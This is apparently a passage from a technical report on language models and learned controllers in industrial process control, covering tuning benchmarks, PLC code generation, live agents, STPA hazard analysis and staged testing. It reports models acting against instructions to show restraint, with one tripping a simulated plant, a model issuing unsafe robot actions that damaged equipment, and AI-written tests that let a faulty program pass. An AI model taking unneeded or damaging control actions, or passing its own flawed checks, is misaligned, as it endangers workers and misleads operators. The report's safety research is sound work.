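Suppose the model sets a new target every five minutes and takes one minute to reply. The data behind each target are one minute old when it takes effect and six minutes old when the next one replaces it. If one call fails and the plant keeps the last target, the data are 11 minutes old by the time a new target arrives. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) points out that engineers can analyse these problems with existing methods for control over unreliable networks, treating response time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message.

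Some experiments leave out the effect of the language model's response delay. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a 2025 study of laboratory heaters, variable response times were a problem in the first trials on real equipment. The study then used emulated equipment that paused for a fixed 30 seconds while the model planned its next move, which a real plant cannot do.

Unit errors can be hard to spot because the wrong number may look reasonable. The tray temperature controller has a gain of 3 and an integral time of 10 steps, but some software uses the integral gain instead, which is 3/10, or 0.3. If the model returns 0.3 and the DCS uses it as the integral time, the integral action becomes 33 times as strong as intended.

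The contents of the prompt also affect control. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. At first, the prompt listed the target and measured product composition but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 left the composition 13.6 percentage points off target in all three runs. When Alhazmi added the difference to the prompt, the error fell to 0.2 points.

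A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The hosting service can change the model's behaviour too. Rosenthal asked for replies without step-by-step reasoning, but the hosting service's software left the reasoning on. A plant therefore needs to test and record the hosting service and its settings, as well as the model's name.

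### Tuning PID controllers

The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) distinguishes offline tuning from tuning in the loop, where the language model receives the result of each change and proposes another. In July 2026, Shou and colleagues tested repeated tuning on 200 simulated processes. All had a pure delay, and half had one lag while the other half had two. They calculated good PID gains for each process using internal model control (IMC), a standard method that derives gains from a process model, and then deliberately distorted some of them.

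The models had up to eight attempts to repair each controller. Gains passed if the simulated response settled within 5 percent of the setpoint, overshot it by less than 15 percent and ended with an error below 1 percent.

| Model | Passed at the first attempt | Passed within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without extra training | 15.5% | 15.5% |
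| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on tuning examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning added | 94% | 95% |

Qwen3-0.6B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor at the plant. Without extra training, it passed mostly by copying gains from the examples in its prompt. When it failed, it returned the same gains in every later attempt, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the answer is correct. The team then trained it on 40,000 records with IMC gains as the answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, gains that failed a Routh test or had no phase margin (the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable) received the lowest possible reward, however good they were otherwise. With longer training, first-attempt success on a separate validation set fell from 54.5 percent at step 100 to 19 percent at step 800, so the team kept the earlier version.

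IMC still had the smallest accumulated error in all four cases that Shou and colleagues compare in detail. However, it was given the exact process model, which engineers at a real plant would first have to estimate. The language models also had an advantage, because some of the starting gains were already good. The simulations left out valve limits, measurement noise and errors in the process model, and Shou and colleagues say their results do not show that the approach is ready for a plant.

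Classical methods also did well in *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026), which tested models that a plant could run on its own computers. One such method, relay tuning, briefly makes a loop oscillate and calculates gains from the oscillation. On a single simulated reactor loop, it had an accumulated error of 0.106, compared with 0.162 for a language model.

Four coupled tanks were much harder. The score combined tracking error and pump movement, and lower was better. Gains from a language model without process knowledge scored 29.7 and relay tuning scored 28.6, both worse than leaving the pumps alone, which scored 22.7. When the prompt included measurements of the coupling and a numerical optimiser refined the gains, the score fell to 12.0. But a classical method that fits a controller to data from one experiment reached 11.1 with the same kind of refinement. Shu and colleagues later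 found that an example in the prompt had revealed part of the answer, so reasoning about the coupling explained less of the improvement than they had first thought.

In one earlier experiment, by Wen, Roberts and colleagues (2026), a language model failed to regulate a water tank when it controlled the process directly. Shou and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, do not name the model. Letting it adjust a PID controller's gains worked better in normal conditions, but the changes became irregular when a measurement drifted for a long time. When a sensor reads wrong, retuning only changes how fast the controller moves the tank to the wrong level.

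*Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (2025) also used live tuning. One agent decided whether the motor's controller needed new gains, and another chose them within a safe range. Such a range limits each gain separately, but engineers still have to test combinations, because two gains that are each acceptable alone can together make a loop oscillate.

### Advisers, offline engineers and live agents

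The consequences of a slow or wrong reply depend on who or what carries it out.

| Role | How a reply reaches the plant | Effect of the model's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person reads it and enters the change | Adds to the person's own delay |
| Offline engineer | Engineers test the new gains or code and install them | None once the new version is running |
| Live agent | Software writes it to the control system | Delays every correction |

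Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose an adviser for model predictive control in drug manufacturing. An operator types a request such as "avoid overshoot", and the language model translates it into controller settings. This could help operators who know the process but not the mathematics. However, an operator who cannot work out the settings may also be unable to recognise bad ones, so asking the operator to approve a simulation of how the process would respond is more useful than asking them to approve a list of numbers.

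*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the role of an offline engineer. The models wrote code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machines and sequences. An offline engineer has time to simulate a change and correct it, but the models had no chance to correct their work. *PLCWorld* ran each program with simulated equipment under several conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Even when its programs passed a basic check of format and signals, 37 percent of cases ended in a failed task or a safety violation.

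One typical program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. Automatic tests can contain the same mistakes as the program they check. In one case, an AI workflow generated tests for a program, and both the program and the tests required a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. The receiver could confirm this only after the gripper let go, so the program passed its tests and then waited forever.

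Stronger models have produced good results offline. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a steering network with 253 adjustable numbers. The network had learned to steer a tractor with a steering delay and lag of 0.2 seconds each, and the models had to adapt it to a tractor with a delay of 0.45 seconds and a lag of 0.75 seconds. Each model succeeded by rewriting the numbers directly, using 25 simulated trials. Both also wrote a working controller into an empty network, which an automated search with the same number of trials failed to do.

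The controllers written by the language models steered the real tractor without human intervention, with errors similar to those of a standard steering rule. Conventionally trained controllers were more accurate but needed far more simulation. Most of the design work took place in single sessions, so Oksanen's results do not establish how often this approach would succeed. Fable's repairs without simulated trials worked only occasionally, which supports giving an offline engineer a simulator.

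### Changes beneath another controller

The tractor network needed repair because the equipment beneath it had become slower. A language model can cause the same problem by retuning an inner loop. In one of Shou and colleagues' cases, the IMC gains passed every check with an accumulated error of 215, and the gains from Qwen3.7-Plus passed with 402. For a setpoint change of 1 with almost no overshoot, the accumulated error is also the loop's average response delay in seconds. An engineer who replaced the IMC gains with the model's could therefore nearly double the delay beneath an outer controller. That can make the outer loop unstable, as the earlier lag example showed. A faster inner loop can also destabilize a policy trained on a slower one.

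A language model that edits the program for one control loop can remove a signal that another controller depends on. Suppose an engineer asks a model to simplify the program for a steam flow loop. The model removes a signal that is true when the valve is fully open, because nothing else in the program uses it. The flow loop still passes its test. But the temperature controller above it used that signal to stop integrating, and now winds up whenever the valve is fully open. If the prompt contains only the flow program, the model cannot detect this dependency.

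Engineers can reduce the risk by including in the prompt every program that reads or writes the loop's signals, and by testing the edited version with the outer controller running. They should also keep the old version ready to restore. If the outer controller has since adapted to the new gains, they may need to switch it off before restoring the old version.

### Language models with live write access

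Alhazmi tested four model configurations on the Tennessee Eastman simulation: Claude Sonnet 5 at two levels of reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models could change setpoints and switch on existing control functions, but could not move valves. Each run began with some of the plant's advanced conventional control functions off. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs when those functions stayed off, and in 3 of 156 runs when a language model had these permissions.

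The language models did less well against good conventional control. With the advanced functions on from the start, the plant never tripped and produced 1,123 cubic metres of product per run, compared with 987 to 1,058 with the language models. A simple set of alarm-response rules also avoided every trip, but the plant produced less and the rules rarely identified the cause of a problem.

The models often acted when they should have done nothing. They intervened in 40 of 60 runs in which basic control would have kept the plant within its limits, despite instructions to show restraint and an exact six-hour forecast. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 made five changes over about six hours. Each passed a simulation check, but the check covered only six hours and tested one change at a time. Together, the changes drained a vessel and tripped the plant seven hours after the last one.

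Alhazmi recommends software that blocks any intervention when the forecast is acceptable without one. This makes the agent less autonomous. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, such a rule cut the share of time the agent ran without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent.

Results on Rosenthal's column were more mixed. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, the accumulated error with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was at most about 36 percent of that with predictive control alone. When the feed changed and the targets should have stayed the same, the error was about ten times that with predictive control alone. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also handled disturbances badly. This suggests using a language model for occasional changes of operating point and leaving disturbances to the controller beneath it.

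*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared ways of checking an agent's commands in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated reactor and distillation column. The agents could change setpoints and start spare pumps, but could not alter PID gains or bypass protection. If nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With checks in place, agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B reduced that number to between 5 and 8.

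The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped 13 times without a check, 7 times when fixed rules tested the evidence and authority for each command, and 15 times when a second call to the same model judged the commands. A judge that shares the agent's weaknesses may approve bad commands and reject good ones. Better checking would not have helped in four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, because no single permitted command could have saved the run.

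Most of these process-control tests used small or inexpensive models, so their failures do not establish how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform in the same role. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. The team stopped the hardware trials after the model repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment. The model seemed better at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely. A distillation column responds far more slowly than a robot arm, which gives a model more time to reply but also means a mistake can go unnoticed for hours.

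### Industrial use by 2026

Industry has taken part in this research. Alhazmi works at the technology centre of the chemical company SABIC, one of Pershing's co-authors works at the drug maker Takeda, and Kim and colleagues based their tasks on 2,201 industrial project files and related documents. But the process-control experiments with live write access used simulated plants or laboratory equipment. They provide no production record comparable to the one at Yokkaichi, where the learned controller was not a language model.

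These studies do not measure how many plants use language models as advisers or to draft code, although a company could do either without changing its control system. For live control, *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) calls direct deployment in safety-critical plants unacceptable because the models give inconsistent replies, invent facts and lack physical understanding. Schall proposes checking each action against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, which record how its equipment, valves and sensors connect. This could catch a command for the wrong valve, but only if the diagrams are up to date.

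## Finding interaction hazards before and during operation

A check against piping diagrams can catch a command for the wrong valve, but not two reasonable commands that conflict or a command that is unsafe only in the current mode. Engineers look for these hazards first on paper and then by testing the connected system in stages. They have to keep looking after start-up because both the plant and the policy change.

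### Three methods of hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists components such as valves, sensors and computers, then asks how each can fail and how that would affect the plant. This works well for a sticking steam valve or a broken data link. But the team can easily overlook a policy that moves a healthy valve at the wrong moment, because no component has failed.

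A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with deviations from the intended operation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as a structured form of team brainstorming from the 1960s. The team takes one section of the plant at a time and forms deviations by combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no reflux", for instance, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards. It can list a learned policy's action as a cause, but the guide words do not prompt it to ask which mode another valve is in.

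System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, looks for hazards by examining a system's commands and feedback. Analysts list the hazards to prevent and diagram every controller, including people, with the commands it sends and the measurements it receives. They then work out when each command would be unsafe and why a controller might send it anyway.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no component failed. In one, an airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

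The pilots knew that they had landed, while the switches still indicated flight. In STPA, a controller's process model is the set of assumptions about the system that its decisions depend on. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* warns that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. When several controllers share a plant, their models can also contradict one another.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive.

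The methods also overlap. At Longford, a team could have identified the brittle heat exchanger from either the HAZOP question "no warm oil" or the FMEA entry "pump stops". A team using STPA would have started with the low-flow trip and asked when stopping the pumps is unsafe. A plant with a good HAZOP can therefore keep it and use STPA for the commands, modes and handovers that a learned controller adds.

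### A worked STPA table

In this example, a policy directly sets the steam and reflux valves of the distillation column. The team wants to prevent excessive pressure, a base that runs dry or fills up, and material of the wrong composition flowing to the next unit. Each cell in the table below gives one way a command could cause one of these hazards. In the table's last column, the safety instrumented system has just shut off the steam because of high pressure.

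| Command | Normal operation | One valve in manual mode | After a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | Adds steam while the condenser is already at full cooling, so pressure rises | Adds reflux to go with extra steam, but the steam valve is in manual, so the column gets too cold | Adds reflux while the steam is off, so liquid fills the base |
| Not given | Does not cut steam as the base level falls, so the base runs dry | Does not cut steam after an operator reduces reflux by hand, so the wrong vapour leaves the top | Does not lower its steam command while the valve is shut, so the valve opens wide at reset |
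| Given too early or late | Adds reflux minutes after adding steam, so the wrong vapour leaves the top | Resumes control before it receives the hand-set opening, so the valve jumps | Adds steam before the condenser is running again, so pressure rises and the column trips again |
| Held too long | Keeps extra steam on after a cold feed has warmed up, so pressure rises | Keeps its reflux command after an operator shuts the steam valve by hand, so liquid fills the base | Keeps the gentle restart heating after full feed returns, so light material leaves at the bottom |

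The earlier column equations show how serious the first manual-mode cell could be. To cool the top by 2 °C without changing the bottom temperature, the policy adds 5 points of reflux and 3.75 points of steam. With the steam valve in manual, only the reflux changes, so the top cools by 5 °C and the bottom by 3 °C, even though the same pair of commands would pass any test in normal mode.

The team next asks why the policy might do this. The mode may not be among its inputs, or the mode signal may arrive late. The DCS may return the accepted command instead of the measured valve position. Perhaps the training simulator never put one valve in manual without the other. The team can derive a test from each possible cause and, from all of them together, a safety requirement that if either valve leaves remote control, the fallback controller takes over the other. That requirement adds another handover,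 which the team also has to analyse.

Comparing the operator's process model with the policy's exposes further problems. Just after the trip, the operator screen may still show the policy's last steam command, say 62 percent, although the valve is shut. An operator who resets the trip may expect the policy to restart from zero. If the policy's memory still contains an hour of steam at 62 percent, its next command may suit a hot column even though the column has cooled.

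The causes of dangerous commands are harder to find when the controller is a neural network. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, point out that ordinary STPA relies on analysing individual control actions, whereas a trained policy spreads its logic across a whole network. They instead look for causes by dividing a task into phases and testing the policy in each one with sensor noise, delayed measurements and slow actuators. They demonstrated the method on a delivery drone and say that it cannot provide formal guarantees. The column table remains useful for a neural policy because its cells describe dangerous commands regardless of what produces them, and experiments can measure how often the policy issues those commands.

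The tables grow quickly. A table covering ten commands, four types of error and six plant states has 240 cells. Checking every pair of commands for conflicts takes 4,320 cells, so a team has to concentrate on commands that share equipment, material or a limit.

### Six stages of testing

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to test AI on dedicated test systems first, then on more realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then in production. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with other US agencies and partners from six countries. (Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.) A plant with old control loops also needs to audit them before this testing starts.

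| Stage | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of existing loops | Oscillation, sticking valves, loops in manual or at a limit | How the loops will respond to the policy |
| Simulation with the real control logic | Windup, mode errors, unsafe restarts, conflicts between loops | Errors in the process model, hardware faults |
| Hardware-in-the-loop trials | Network delays, wrong units, timeouts that do not work | Worn valves, fouling and other effects missing from the process model |
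| Recommendations only | Bad advice in real conditions, limits that only operators know | Instability with the policy in direct control |
| Bounded closed-loop use | Instability and valve problems within the permitted range | Behaviour outside that range or in rare upsets |
| Deliberate dropouts | Jumps at handover, missing alarms, a fallback that does not start | Problems with handover in a severe upset |

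Recordings for the audit must be long enough to show slow oscillations. Five cycles of the 34-minute oscillation in the earlier example take almost three hours. Engineers should repair oscillating loops before they connect the policy.

In simulation, engineers can try every cell of the STPA table under many conditions. Twelve cells, ten starting states, four measurement delays and four valve speeds make 1,920 runs. If each run covers six hours of plant time and the simulator runs 100 times faster than the plant, the full set takes about five days on one computer. Testing on a different process model from the one used in training helps, because a policy may have learned to exploit the training model's errors.

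Hardware-in-the-loop trials connect real control hardware to a simulated process. They run in real time, so the same 1,920 runs would take 16 months. Engineers therefore have to limit these trials to cases that depend on hardware, such as unplugging a network cable, restarting the policy's computer or sending a value in the wrong unit.

When the policy only makes recommendations, as it did for six months at Yokkaichi, operators filter out its bad advice. The most useful record from this stage is therefore which recommendations they rejected and why. The slower pace of manual entry can also hide instability. If the policy outputs increments and an operator enters one every 15 minutes, the same policy can move the valves up to 15 times as fast once software applies an increment every minute.

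When the policy runs in closed loop within bounds, engineers might let it move each valve by up to 2 percentage points either side of an approved position, then by up to 5, then 10. Narrow bounds limit the damage from a bad policy, but they can also hide instability, because an unstable loop may swing between the bounds and look like a small, steady cycle. A policy that spends much of its time at a bound therefore needs investigation. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

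In the dropout tests, staff switch off the policy, interrupt its data, freeze one measurement and put one valve in manual. They can run the tests first on the hardware-in-the-loop system, then on the plant in calm conditions. Nobody should cut off a controller during a severe upset as a test, so evidence for that case has to come from simulation.

### What to log

CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines, but these records alone are not enough to investigate how the AI interacted with the existing control system.

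| Signal | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Requested action | What the policy chose |
| Command after each filter, limit and selector | Which layer changed the request |
| Executed action, such as measured valve position or flow | What the equipment did |
| Active mode of every loop, and who or what changed it | Whether the command could have any effect |
| Measurements used by the policy, with their age | Whether its data were old or wrong |
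| Versions of the policy, safety filter and DCS logic | Which combination was running |
| Alarms, trips and overrides, with reasons | What took control, and when |

Suppose the policy requests that a column's steam valve open to 70 percent, the command after all limits is 60, and the valve is at 40. A limit explains the 10-point gap between the request and the command. The 20-point gap between the command and the valve position could come from a sticking valve, a trip or manual mode, and the mode and trip records help narrow down the cause. Someone who saw only a log of requests would think the valve had opened to 70 percent.

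Sampling too slowly can hide an oscillation or make it look like a slower one. If a database stores one value a minute, a swing that repeats exactly every 4 seconds looks like a constant, because every sample falls at the same point in the cycle. A swing that repeats every 4.1 seconds looks like one with a period of about 2.7 minutes. Engineers could then spend days looking for a slow process fault when the cause is a fast timer. Many plant databases also discard small changes to save space, which they should not do for signals used to detect oscillations.

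### Management of change

Management of change is the procedure a plant uses to review a modification before it takes effect. For a learned controller, the approval should cover the tested combination of policy, safety filter, DCS logic and equipment. The DCS can compare the installed software versions with the approved ones and keep the policy switched off if they differ. Valves and sensors have no version numbers, so the maintenance procedure has to trigger the review.

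Engineers do not have to repeat every test after every change. After changing a PID gain, they need to run a simulation with the new logic and a short bounded run. After replacing a valve, they also need to audit its loop. After retraining the policy, they need to repeat every stage except the audit, although the recommendation stage can be shorter if the new version rarely disagrees with the old one.

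Frequent retraining adds to the work of finding interaction hazards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the function's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. A plant could run automated simulations on each update, but months of trouble-free operation before the update would still be evidence about a different policy.

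CISA also advises companies to add the AI's failure states to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators then have instructions for running the column without the policy.

### How little a quiet trial proves

If failures occur at a constant average rate, the 95 percent upper bound on that rate after a time $T$ without any is

$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

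Control Global reports no manual takeover during the 840-hour run at Yokkaichi, which puts the bound at about 31 takeovers a year. The four years without a model-related problem give the bound of 0.75 a year calculated earlier. The true rates may be far lower, but these records alone cannot show it. A controller that caused one problem a month on average would still have a 32 percent chance of completing an 840-hour trial without one.

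Rates that matter for safety are much lower. The safety standard IEC 61511 lets engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, only if the system meets the standard's requirements. Demonstrating even that rate with 95 percent confidence would take 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure. Ten columns could provide the evidence in 3.4 years, but only if their equipment, control logic and policies were alike.

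The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The Yokkaichi run took place in January and February, so it provided no evidence about how the policy handles summer heat. A month of operation without a trip also provides no evidence about how the policy handles a restart after one.

For such events, it is better to count how often the policy faced them. After $n$ independent handovers without a failure, the upper bound on the chance of failure per handover is

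$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If twenty dropout tests all succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability that a handover fails is 14 percent. DeepMind and Trane switched controllers every day for three months, which provides about 90 handovers. If all of them went well, the bound would fall to 3.3 percent. Three months of uninterrupted operation would provide no evidence about handovers.

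### Standards, laws and official guidance

The main standards and laws regulate protection systems, products and cybersecurity. They deal with interaction between controllers only in part or indirectly.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it contributes on interaction |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment | Covers the protection that has to act when control fails |
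| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, for information | Discusses supervision of AI, switching, and conventional protection around it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft | Is to add requirements on similar subjects |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Published in December 2025, voluntary | Covers delay, compatibility, coupling and new failure states |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Makes classification depend partly on the effects of a failure |
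| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by August 2028 | Requires linked machines to stop together where necessary |

The current IEC 61511 set still includes the 2016 edition of Part 1 (IEC, 2026). Most learned controllers are outside the safety instrumented system, so the standard concerns them mainly as a possible cause of demands on that system.

Its parent standard, IEC 61508, is broader and requires engineers to determine the hazards of both the equipment and its control system (Gibson, 2022, *Risk Informed Design*). A learned controller becomes part of that control system, so it makes sense to include its interactions. Gibson's organisation, the Electric Power Research Institute, uses STPA for this purpose. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

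ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The arrangement at Yokkaichi is an example of the last case. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them, but the comment period on the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed only in April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development in October.

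That paper also explains the scheme's usage levels, which run from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that is separate enough to have no effect on a safety function. Separate wiring alone is a weak argument for level D. A controller that reads no safety sensor and cannot write to the safety system can still increase the demand on that system by running the column so close to a limit that trips become 20 times as frequent.

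CISA and its partners give the most direct guidance on learned controllers in existing plants. They advise companies to test for delay and compatibility, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and limit active control by AI without human involvement. They also warn that tighter coupling can make cascading failures more likely, and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They do not prescribe a stability test or a way to compare the assumptions of different controllers.

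In its security recommendations, CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant network and give the AI no lasting access back in. An AI that only advises operators can work this way, but closed-loop control is harder to accommodate because a policy that moves valves needs a permanent route for its commands. Running the policy inside the plant network avoids an outside connection, though software updates still have to be brought in.

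The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend largely on whether the AI is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Calling a policy a steam-saving tool is therefore not enough to exclude it if a wrong command could fill the column's base and injure someone. A hazard analysis may thus decide the policy's legal classification. The exclusion and its exception leave open whether that analysis should assume the plant's trips work.

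A safety component is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product that needs outside assessment or has a listed use. The listed uses include the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. A policy controlling a butadiene column may therefore fall outside these duties even if its failure would be dangerous. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component.

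Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation already has a rule on interaction, carried over from the directive it replaces. When machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. The rule would suit the heat exchanger at Longford, where cold liquid kept flowing in after the warm oil had stopped, but the regulation covers machines, not whole process plants.

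European grid rules may soon limit forced oscillations, one kind of interaction hazard. ENTSO-E says the limit in the proposed connection code will apply to battery storage and other converter-connected generation as well as wind turbines. The limit is on the oscillations a site causes on the grid, so it would cover a learned plant-level controller even if the code doesn't mention AI.
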